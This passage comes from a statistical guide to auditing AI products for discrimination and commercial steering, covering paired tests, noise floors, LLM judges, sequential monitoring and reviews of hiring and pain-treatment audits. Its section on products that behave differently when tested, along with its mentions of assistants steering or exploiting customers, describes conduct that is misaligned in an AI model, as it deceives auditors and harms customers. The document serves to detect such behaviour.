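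As with any records of ordinary use, a gap between groups of donors may only mean that they asked different questions. Donors are also unrepresentative. Of the 300 recruited by Karnam and colleagues, 61 percent were men and only four were 65 or older, and all needed at least 100 conversations to take part. Donations are better for finding out what people ask and for noticing patterns that an auditor can then test with matched requests.

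Conversations with a chatbot can include medical problems, money worries and details about other people. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned participants that some risk of a confidentiality breach would remain, and removed details such as locations from the messages it quoted. Karnam and colleagues don't share their data and will delete it within three years of the project's end. That protects the donors but prevents other researchers from checking the results.

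### The supplier's own logs

A supplier's logs can cover all its customers, including those who would never volunteer for a study. They can also include the instructions, model version and commission rates in force at the time, if the supplier recorded them. OpenAI used its own data to estimate that requests for product or service recommendations made up roughly 2 percent of ChatGPT conversations in 2025, a share that an outsider could not have measured. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, independent evaluators have to accept such company reports without verifying them.

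Like donated conversations, logs rarely contain the comparison an audit needs. The supplier can most easily create that comparison, for example by removing the commission from a travel assistant's instructions and running the same questions again. It can also run a randomised A/B test on real customers. Morosini and colleagues regard such experiments by platforms as the strongest evidence of cause, but note that they are rare and happen only when the company chooses to run them.

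Because customers wrote their messages for another purpose, the supplier needs a lawful basis for using them in an audit and should remove identifying details. An outside auditor generally needs the supplier's cooperation or a legal right of access, such as the one the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers.

### Questions, places and accounts

The questions put to a product determine what an audit can find. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took theirs from two public collections of chatbot conversations, whose users were unusually interested in technology, and kept the original spelling. To keep the questions comparable, they excluded any that mentioned a price, a place, a date or a particular product. The results therefore apply to broad requests such as "best budget monitor", and may not hold for a shopper with $300 who is choosing between two models.

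Harvey and colleagues asked Rufus questions that Amazon had suggested or had reported shoppers asking. A supplier is likely to choose examples that its product handles well, so poor answers to them are especially strong evidence of a problem.

Location matters because shops, prices and search results differ between countries. Using a single location, as the product-recommendation audit did with Dutch addresses, removes one source of variation but limits the findings to that place. The audit's questions were mostly in English, so its findings also don't represent what Dutch consumers usually see.

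The type of account an auditor uses can also affect which outputs they collect. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), as of May 2026 ads could appear below ChatGPT's answers for eligible users of its Free and Go plans. An auditor on a different plan could miss those ads.

Whether to switch off memory depends on the audit's purpose. With memory off and a new session for every question, an earlier question can't influence a later answer, which makes matched requests easier to compare. But if the audit is about the answers regular customers get, switching off memory removes part of what the auditor is trying to measure.

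### Unannounced changes and good records

Suppliers can change a product without telling anyone. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) describes a test in which chatbots were repeatedly asked to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In late October 2025, the web version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave scores from 10 to 92. Two weeks later, its scores had settled at an average of 71. Grok's API averaged 24.8 both times, so an auditor who tested only the API would have missed the change. xAI published no explanation, although Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's hidden instructions.

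The API's behaviour can also change while the model's name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5's API with another project's results from August, using the same 14 opening messages. Harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one in August, and the ratio had roughly reversed by October.

If a product is updated during an audit, an auditor who tests men's names one week and women's names the next could mistake the effect of the update for discrimination. To avoid this, Wang, Baumann and colleagues waited until every session was ready for a question, then submitted it to all of them within seconds. If simultaneous requests are impractical, the auditor can test the names from both groups in a single random order. Repeating a small set of questions throughout the audit also helps to show when the product has changed.

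Nobody can go back and query last month's version of a product, so other people can check an audit only if the auditor kept good records. These should include each request's exact wording, time, location, account type and settings, and any model name displayed. The auditor should save the original answer along with its label, because the label may be wrong. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues saved the web pages, screenshots and network traffic, which contained details that never appeared on the screen. The auditor should also record failed requests. Without them, a reader could not tell that the findings on AI Overviews rest on only 134 of 351 searches.

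### Products that behave differently when tested

A product may behave differently during a test even if its supplier doesn't intend it to. Software that detects bots may block an automated session or send it to another version of the product. A model may also answer an artificial-sounding question differently from an ordinary one. A supplier that knows when the audit will take place and which accounts the auditor will use could also deliberately improve the answers for those accounts alone.

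Unannounced tests make it harder for a supplier to prepare for an audit. They work best when the requests resemble ordinary ones in wording, timing and origin, so that the supplier can't easily pick them out. But the questions are still artificial, and unannounced tests are the most likely to conflict with terms of service, so a regulator with legal powers is better placed to run them than a university team.

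Auditors can separately check the test results against logs of real conversations. Suppose a booking assistant recommends the commission-paying hotel in 10 percent of test conversations, but in 40 percent of customers' logged conversations about similar trips in the same week. The gap may exist because the customers had different budgets or worded their questions differently. The auditor can test this by taking a random sample of the logged questions, removing identifying details, and submitting the questions from test accounts under the same conditions. If the rate rises to 40 percent, the original test questions were unrepresentative. If it stays near 10 percent, the assistant is treating the test accounts differently, and the supplier has to explain why.

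## Telling a real difference from chance

Suppose an auditor submits each of 1,000 job applications to an AI recruitment assistant twice, once with a name from group A and once with a name from group B. The assistant selects 520 of the group A versions and 500 of the group B versions for interview. Whether chance could explain that two-percentage-point gap depends on how the auditor analyses the pairs.

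### Comparing matched answers

| | Yes to version B | No to version B |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes to version A** | 480 | 40 |
| **No to version A** | 20 | 460 |

In 940 pairs the assistant gave both versions the same answer, and these pairs carry no information about which group it favours. McNemar's test uses only the other 60, which statisticians call discordant pairs. If the name makes no difference, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, so the auditor would expect about 30 of each kind. With b pairs favouring A and c favouring B, the test statistic is:

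χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|40 − 20| − 1)² / 60 = 6.02

The 1 corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. The p-value is about 0.014. When an audit has few discordant pairs, auditors calculate the exact probability instead, as in Liu's travel audit, where all 8 discordant pairs differed in the same direction.

An auditor who ignored the pairing would treat the two groups as 2,000 unrelated applications. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much the gap typically varies by chance, would be √(2 × 0.51 × 0.49 / 1,000), or 2.2 percentage points. A two-point gap is smaller than that, and its p-value is about 0.37. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.4 to 6.4 points without the pairing and from 0.5 to 3.5 points with it.

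The difference arises because some applications are much stronger than others. The unpaired calculation counts this variation as noise, although both groups had the same applications. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired analysis for any comparison on shared questions and calls the gain in precision "free". Paired analysis also works when the answer is a number, such as a salary. The auditor subtracts one answer from the other in each pair and divides the average difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n.

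In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 24,024 pairs of applications. The model's answer was yes for only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and for only the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap of 2.12 percentage points is close to the recruitment assistant's, but McNemar's statistic is 186.

Pairing works only if both groups get the same applications. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reworded their instructions for a subset of applications, and this seemed to reverse the result, with Black-sounding names scoring 0.32 points lower. But the two groups in that subset had different applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording fell to 0.01 points.

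### The noise floor

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so some or all of the 60 discordant pairs might have appeared even if both versions had carried the same name. Before interpreting any difference between groups, the auditor should measure the noise floor, which is how often the product changes its answer when the auditor repeats a request.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a medical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases and compared every pair of runs on the same case. The agent's decisions differed in 8.7 percent of pairs, which is its overall instability floor. The floor was 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled substances, which the instructions had left undefined. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent,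 and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its floor. An auditor should therefore measure the floor separately for each product and each kind of decision.

In a small pilot, the same researchers changed how they described the patient and compared 24 decisions with those for a reference patient. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, changed 6 of the 24 decisions, and repeating the reference description word for word changed 5. Without that repeat, the 6 changes could have looked like bias. The researchers later found that one prompt in the reference condition had extra wording, so they draw no conclusion about bias from the pilot.

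The share of pairs in which the answer changes is the flip rate. It is a poor way to find small biases. If the assistant says yes to version A with probability p and to version B with probability q, the chance that the two answers differ is:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½ [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The expression in square brackets is the sum of the two versions' noise floors, so a bias raises the rate of discordant pairs above the average of those floors by only the square of the bias. Suppose p is 0.55 and q is 0.45 for each of 1,000 applications. Noise alone would produce about 495 discordant pairs, and the ten-point bias raises that to only 505. But on average, 302.5 of those 505 pairs favour A and 202.5 favour B. McNemar's statistic for that split is 19.4, with a p-value of about 1 in 100,000.

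McNemar's test needs no correction for the noise floor, because noise alone pushes as many pairs one way as the other. The auditor still needs the floor to interpret a flip rate, to plan the size of the audit and to say anything about a particular application. The test can miss opposite biases that cancel out. To find them, the auditor has to run both versions of each application many times.

The floor is itself an estimate. Bellibatlu and colleagues first measured theirs on four cases and got 13.6 percent instead of 8.7 percent. *Exact on Paper* (2026) compared three restarts of one model on the same questions. One pair of restarts differed on 25 answers and another pair on 62. The paper recommends at least three repetitions.

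The auditor should also construct the repeats in the same way as the comparison between groups. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, by Young and Matthews, controlled the seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices. When a prompt was repeated with a new seed, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its decision on strong opioids 17.9 percent of the time. Changing both the seed and the patient's stated race or sex changed 19.3 percent of decisions. Changing race or sex while keeping the seed changed only 5.7 percent, which seems far below the rate for repeats, but those repeats used new seeds.

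An auditor can reduce the noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that this eliminated the noise in three of the four models they ran on their own computer, but a model they reached through an API still gave inconsistent answers in 22 of 960 comparisons. Setting the temperature to zero also changes what the auditor is testing. Suppose a name lowers the chance of a yes from 90 to 60 percent. At temperature zero, the assistant would say yes to both versions, and the audit would not show the bias. If the name lowers the chance from 51 to 49 percent, the assistant would always say yes to one version and no to the other. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. An audit at temperature zero, like those by Gao and colleagues and by Vohra and Ravikiran, describes a product that runs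 at that setting.

### Many answers to one scenario

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose the 1,000 pairs came from only 50 applications, each sent 20 times in both versions. If the assistant happens to favour version A of one application, it will probably do so in many of the 20 repeats, so those repeats contain less information than 20 separate applications. Statisticians call such a group of related answers a cluster. The variance grows by a factor of roughly:

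1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of pairs per cluster and ρ is the correlation between pairs in the same cluster. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and the 1,000 pairs carry about as much information as 345 independent pairs. McNemar's statistic falls from 6.02 to about 2.1, and the p-value rises to about 0.15.

A standard error can be much too small if it treats related questions as independent. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

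A bootstrap over scenarios accounts for clustering without estimating ρ. The auditor draws 50 applications at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time an application is drawn, all its answers are included. The auditor calculates the gap in the new sample, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range containing the middle 95 percent of the gaps as the confidence interval. Gao and colleagues did this with 6,006 job postings that each supplied four pairs. Their interval for GPT-3.5-turbo was 1.82 to 2.43 points, and the correction changed none of their main conclusions.

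No method of analysis can make up for having too few scenarios. Young and Matthews wrote six pain cases for the first part of their study. If identity makes no difference, the average gap in each case is equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns of signs. The smallest possible two-sided p-value, reached when all six gaps have the same sign, is therefore 2/64, or 0.031. This is too high to remain significant after correction for the seven identities they compared with the reference patient, so they relied on 50 other cases for their main analysis. The bootstrap is also only approximate with so few clusters, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the usual formulas for clustered standard errors become unreliable in small samples.

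Asking each question more than once makes the average score more precise, but only up to a limit. In an example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions the auditor chose. The auditor can keep reducing that part by adding questions.

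Responses also cluster by name. In the part of Young and Matthews's study that identified patients by name, Gemma 3 12B rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. An auditor who used only that name for White men would have mistaken the effect of one name for a difference between groups.

### Testing many things at once

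An auditor who tests 20 independent differences at the 5 percent level has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false positive if the product treats everyone alike. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5 percent. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial bias, so their threshold was 0.05/14, or 0.0036. The results for two models, with p-values of 0.019 and 0.041, were no longer significant.

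The Holm procedure gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, then the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the differences the auditor reports. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k whose p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m. All the results up to that rank count as significant. Suppose an audit makes ten comparisons, and the four not shown here have p-values above 0.1:

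| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.060 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Bonferroni leaves two significant differences, Holm three and Benjamini-Hochberg five.

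The choice between the Bonferroni correction and controlling the false discovery rate depends on what the auditor will do with the results. If each result could become an accusation against a company, even one false positive is serious. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a résumé audit, used Bonferroni for 18 comparisons because it treated each as a separate finding. An auditor who is looking for problems to retest can tolerate a few false leads, and controlling the false discovery rate will miss fewer real differences.

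The result also depends on which comparisons the auditor corrects together. Young and Matthews found six significant differences when they applied the Holm correction to sets of seven comparisons, and none when they controlled the false discovery rate across all 1,386. Neither answer is wrong, but an auditor who has already seen the results can pick the grouping that gives the conclusion they want. The correction must also cover every comparison the auditor made. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison by default, including any the user might prefer not to report.

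### When an audit finds no difference

If an audit finds no significant difference, an equivalence test can show whether any real difference is negligible or the audit was too small. The auditor sets a margin in advance, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the real difference is smaller. This usually means checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. The interval is 90 percent instead of 95 because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, each at the 5 percent level.

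For the recruitment assistant, the paired 90 percent interval is 0.7 to 3.3 points. The gap is statistically significant, but it also counts as equivalent to zero if the margin is five points, though not if it is three. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to −1.7 to 5.7 points, and the audit would then show neither a difference nor equivalence within five points.

The margin is a judgement about harm, so the auditor has to justify it. Vohra and Ravikiran took theirs from the disparities published in an earlier study, because they wanted to know whether those disparities would reappear. Young and Matthews chose one point on a ten-point pain scale, half the change that patients consider important. They acknowledged that this was generous for detecting bias and also reported results for margins of half a point and a quarter of a point.

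An auditor should also report the smallest effect the audit could reliably have detected. For 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, this effect is about 2.80 (1.96 + 0.84) times the standard error. The paired standard error for the recruitment assistant is 0.77 points, so the smallest detectable gap is 2.2 points. Without the pairing, it would be 6.3 points.

Vohra and Ravikiran also checked their method by planting biases of known size in the data. They estimated a planted bias of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.10 at 0.08, but the interval for the smaller one included zero. The method works for large biases but is less convincing for biases as small as those in dispute. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the published one only after they added 12,000 more ranked candidates. In lending and medical triage, the smallest effects they could detect were two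 to three times as large as the published penalty, so finding no effect there didn't rule out a penalty of the published size.

A question may also be unable to reveal a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, and the models declared a tie every time. They also tied every time when the applications differed only in a hobby. Because the instructions allowed ties, these answers don't show whether the models have a racial preference.

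### Using a language model to label the answers

Auditors can count yes-or-no answers directly, but they must read a paragraph of advice to decide whether it steers the customer toward a sponsored hotel. When there are thousands of answers, they usually have a language model, called an LLM judge, label them, and its mistakes become part of the audit's result.

The first step in checking an LLM judge is to compare its labels with people's. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used two LLM judges to label replies from sales assistants and had two people label 300 of the replies independently. The two people's agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.90 on whether a reply pushed the seller's preferred option, but only 0.69 on whether it exploited something the customer had disclosed. On the 252 replies where the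 two people agreed, the judges' joint label matched theirs 96 percent of the time, but those replies were probably easier to label.

Even a good judge can badly overstate how common a rare behaviour is. Its sensitivity is the share of steering answers that it correctly flags, and its specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists developed in the 1970s for imperfect medical tests:

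true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 10 percent of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.85, or 5.9 percent. Out of 10,000 answers, about 588 really steer the customer, and the judge flags 529 of them. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,412, or 471 answers, so nearly half of its 1,000 flags are mistakes.

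Auditors estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample of answers that people have labelled, so the confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in those estimates. If people labelled 200 steering answers and 200 others, the 95 percent interval around 5.9 percent is roughly 2.5 to 9.3 percent. Treating sensitivity and specificity as exact would give 5.2 to 6.6 percent, which is far too narrow. Lee and colleagues show that auditors can get a narrower valid interval by choosing which answers people label. When steering is rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so it helps to label more of the other answers. With 50 steering answers and 350 others, the same 400 labels give an interval of about 3.2 to 8.6 percent.

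Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the judge's rate for all the answers and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in a sample. If the judge flags 10 percent of all answers, and people flag four percentage points fewer than the judge in the sample, the estimate is 6 percent. This method can be more precise, but Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the labelled sample isn't typical of the full set. Their preferred formula avoids that bias as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the sample and the full set. That formula works badly with a weak judge, because its denominator approaches zero as the judge's labels get closer to random guesses.

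To compare groups, the auditor also needs to know whether the judge's error rates are the same for both. If sensitivity and specificity are equal across groups, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so the judge above would shrink it by 15 percent. Unequal error rates can produce an observed gap when there is no true gap. Suppose the assistant steers 10 percent of customers in each group, but the judge's specificity is 0.95 for one group and 0.92 for the other. The judge would flag 13.5 percent of answers in the first group and 16.2 percent in the second.

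Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found this problem in a test of whether pressure from a user makes models state falsehoods about things that don't exist. An automatic scorer, which passed ambiguous answers to an LLM judge, looked accurate overall, with an F1 score of 0.916 out of 1. By its labels, one kind of pressure raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points. When a different model relabelled the same 300 matched cases, the increase was only 2.3 points and no longer distinguishable from zero. No people labelled these answers, so the second model could be wrong too, but Crayton's advice to check the judge on matched answers from both conditions applies either way. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a similar warning about using one set of error rates to correct the results for several models.

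### Monitoring a product over time

A supplier may want to test its product continuously so it can respond as soon as a bias appears, but repeating an ordinary significance test raises the chance of a false alarm. If the product is fair and each monthly test uses new data and a 5 percent significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. If each batch is instead added to the earlier data and the total is tested, the chance rises more slowly, to about 14 percent after five equally spaced tests and 19 percent after ten. It still approaches 100 percent if testing continues indefinitely.

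The auditor could use a stricter threshold at each look, for example by halving it every time, but real biases then take longer to detect. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a method that lets the auditor check after every pair. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the product is biased. After each pair, the auditor multiplies the current wealth by:

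1 + λd

Here d is 1 if only version A gets a yes, −1 if only version B does, and 0 if the answers match. The auditor chooses λ, the size and direction of the bet, before seeing the pair. If the product is fair, d averages zero and no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks. The auditor therefore sets the alarm at 20, which is 1/0.05.

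With λ = 0.3, each pair that favours A multiplies the wealth by 1.3, and each pair that favours B multiplies it by 0.7. After the recruitment assistant's 40 and 20 discordant pairs, the wealth is:

1.3⁴⁰ × 0.7²⁰ = 28.8

The test would have raised the alarm. A small bet of λ = 0.1 would have brought the wealth to only 5.5, and a large bet of λ = 0.8 would have lost almost everything, because each pair favouring B would have reduced the wealth by 80 percent.

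A fixed λ of 0.3 detects only a bias toward A. To watch for bias in both directions, the auditor can put half the stake on each. The total after 1,000 pairs is then 14.4, below the 20 needed for an alarm, although the same data were significant under McNemar's test. At the same rate, the total would reach 20 after about 1,100 pairs. This method needs more pairs because it lets the auditor check the results at any time.

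Nobody knows the best λ in advance, so Chugg and colleagues start at zero and adjust it after each pair, using only earlier results. They show that the expected time to an alarm grows a little faster than 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the gap, so halving the gap somewhat more than quadruples the expected number of pairs needed to detect it.

A supplier may not want an alarm for a trivial gap. To ignore gaps of up to ε, the auditor plays two games, one with the multiplier 1 + λ(d − ε) and the other with 1 + λ(−d − ε), and sounds the alarm if either reaches 40. The method also works if the product changes during monitoring. In one experiment, Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and the test detected the change. But the test may miss a bias that disappears quickly.

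*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) adapts the betting method to detect changes in a model's behaviour, and *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) extends it to many streams of data at once. A simple way to monitor ten groups is to apply the Bonferroni correction again, raising each alarm threshold from 20 to 200. With any number of groups, the auditor should keep drawing new scenarios, because a quirk in a fixed set of questions can trigger an alarm.

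### What to decide before collecting data

Many of these choices can change the result, so the auditor should make them before seeing any answers. Preregistration means depositing a dated analysis plan in a public registry before collecting the data. A supplier that doesn't want to publish its plan could deposit it with an outside party instead.

The plan should name one main comparison and say exactly what counts as a yes, a recommendation or a case of steering. It should list the scenarios and names, the number of repeats, and the sample size with the calculation behind it. It should also fix the statistical test, the clusters, which comparisons to correct together for multiple testing, the equivalence margin and the rule for stopping. If an LLM judge will label the answers, the plan should specify the model, its instructions and how many answers people will check.

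An audit also needs a rule for handling refusals and failed answers. If an assistant refuses to advise one group more often than another, an auditor who discards refusals removes part of the difference from the results. Young and Matthews had 70 invalid answers out of 58,080, and they tested whether these depended on the patient's identity before excluding them.

Their work also shows that even a small unplanned choice can change a result. They did not preregister it, and they disclose that they wrote the final versions of their first study's hypotheses after seeing its results. While they were testing the analysis script for the second study, one corrected p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 although its data had not changed. The script drew random numbers for all the comparisons from a single sequence, so adding another model changed the draws for the rest. They then gave each comparison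 its own sequence and increased the number of draws.

An auditor with a plan can still follow up an unexpected result. After seeing their first results, Vohra and Ravikiran ran five further analyses, which they reported separately from the 36 planned comparisons.

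## Testing for discrimination

Suppose a company uses an AI recruitment assistant to screen job applications. An auditor who tests it for discrimination can ask three separate questions:

- Does the answer change when only a sign of the applicant's identity, such as a name, changes?
- Do outcomes differ between the groups of people who actually apply?
- Does the assistant work less well for some people, for example those who write in a dialect?

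A product can do well on one test for discrimination and badly on another. COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, does not take race as an input, so an auditor who changed only a defendant's race would find no difference in the score. But *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes a 2016 investigation that compared the predictions with what defendants later did. The investigation found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to get a higher-risk label and then not reoffend.

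The questions also require different data. An auditor can test the effect of an identity cue with matched requests from invented people. Comparing real outcomes requires records of what happened to people and which groups they belong to. Comparing service quality requires a measure of quality, such as the share of correct answers.

### The four-fifths ratio

American employers often judge differences in real outcomes by the four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that federal agencies adopted in 1978. The employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, a disparity the employer may have to justify.

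The rule can disagree with a significance test. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply:

| Selection rates | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1.5% | 0.75 | Fails | 0.39 |
| 90% and 80% | 0.89 | Passes | about 4 in 10 billion |

In the first row, the employer selected 20 people from one group and 15 from the other, a difference that chance could easily produce, but the ratio doesn't account for chance. If both groups had a true selection rate of 2 percent, one group's observed rate would still fall below four-fifths of the other's nearly half the time. With about 5,300 applicants from each group, rates of 2 and 1.5 percent would be significantly different at the 5 percent level.

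In the second row, the employer selected 100 fewer people from one group than from the other, and chance is not a believable explanation. The employer rejected 20 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other, but it passes because the rule compares only selection rates. When the highest selection rate is 90 percent, another group's rate can fall to 72 percent before the ratio drops to 0.8.

The Guidelines allow for both problems. Under them, a smaller difference may count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. An auditor should report both groups' rates as well as the gap, so that readers can calculate whichever ratio they need.

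### Names in real conversations

OpenAI published an early large audit of this kind, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), based on real ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT can store a user's name and draw on it in later chats, so the researchers took the opening message of a stored conversation and generated new answers to it as if the user had a different name. They stopped after the first answer, because a user who had received a different answer might have written something else next.

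The conversations were private, so the researchers had a language model read them after software had removed identifying details. The model compared pairs of answers and judged whether the difference reinforced a harmful stereotype, as it would if ChatGPT advised Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. People checked the model's judgements using conversations from two public collections.

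ChatGPT's answers vary, so John might get the nursing advice next time. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes. If 3 percent of pairs fit a stereotype and 2 percent reversed it, the net rate would be 1 percent.

Across six models, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 percent for a random sample of English messages. The researchers sorted about a third of the messages into 66 common tasks and found that the rate varied by task. It was above 2 percent when users asked GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, for a story, but stayed below 1 percent on every task for the other models. The researchers found no significant differences between groups in the accuracy or clarity of the answers.

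The study also compared four models with versions from before reinforcement learning, the late stage of training in which developers reward preferred answers. On the tasks it examined, the finished models' biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller.

The results for race are less certain, because the model's judgements matched those of human raters closely on gender stereotypes but less well on racial ones. Outsiders can't repeat the study because the conversations are private. The study also tests only the effect of the name. People from different groups may write about different subjects or in different styles, and the study would miss any bias that follows from those differences.

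### Hiring audits since 2024

Later audits of hiring have mostly found small gaps, and in recent models these gaps often favour the groups that employers have historically disadvantaged. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of applications and asked whether to invite the candidates to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. This is somewhat larger than the 1.6-point gap economists found when they sent applications to 108 large American companies.

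None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names. After correction for the number of models tested, seven favoured Black-sounding names, by between 0.61 and 3.01 points, and the other six had no significant gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. The smallest of those ten gaps was not significant after correction.

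Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training overcorrected the original bias and then became more precise. OpenAI's models fit that account. The gap in favour of White-sounding names fell from 2.12 points in GPT-3.5-turbo to −0.61 in GPT-4o-mini, and was a statistically insignificant −0.14 in GPT-5.4-mini. But the researchers didn't test the effect of training, and a single model is weak evidence of what models were like in 2023.

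Gaps like these can pass or fail the four-fifths rule, depending on what share of applicants the model selects. A gap of 2.12 points fails only if the favoured group's selection rate is below 10.6 percent. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, employers called back about 9.7 percent of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.5 percent of those with Black-sounding names, a ratio of 0.67, which is below four-fifths.

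Morla and colleagues' *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, also found that names suggesting White men scored lowest wherever a difference remained after statistical correction. They say this is the finding they would most expect to fail in a replication. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five other models on the same invented applications and found no difference that remained after correction. The models' ratings of job applicants did differ in the same direction, with Black-sounding names scoring 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale.

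A model that favours women in one task can disadvantage them in another. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B significantly favoured women's applications in Gao and colleagues' audit, but was one of the four models that advised women to aim for lower salaries in Born and colleagues' audit. A supplier therefore can't use a hiring audit to show that a salary adviser built on the same model is fair.

### Pain treatment

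In American hospitals, patients from ethnic minorities get less pain treatment than White patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews tested whether language models repeat this pattern. They gave the same patient eight identities, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. The description stated the patient's race and sex in one condition and implied them through the patient's name in another.

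Their first study used four models and six cases. Ratings of pain severity differed by no more than 0.12 points on a ten-point scale. The results for strong opioids were much less precise, and the researchers could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The study could therefore have missed a disparity as large as the one in an emergency department study they cite, where 45 percent of women and 56 percent of men with similar pain scores received an opioid.

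The second study added 50 cases written by a clinician and tested 17 models in 24 configurations. None of its 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On the clinician's cases, 229 of the 238 differences in how often a model offered an opioid were statistically equivalent to zero within a margin of ten percentage points. This is much better evidence than the first study gave, although that margin still allows differences that would matter to patients.

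In these tests, recommendations differed far more between models than between patients of different races or sexes. When the clinician's cases stated the patient's identity, the share of answers recommending the higher dose for a White man ranged from 6 percent for one model to 93 percent for another. A hospital's choice of model could therefore have a larger effect on a patient's treatment than the patient's race or sex.

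### Choosing the identity cue

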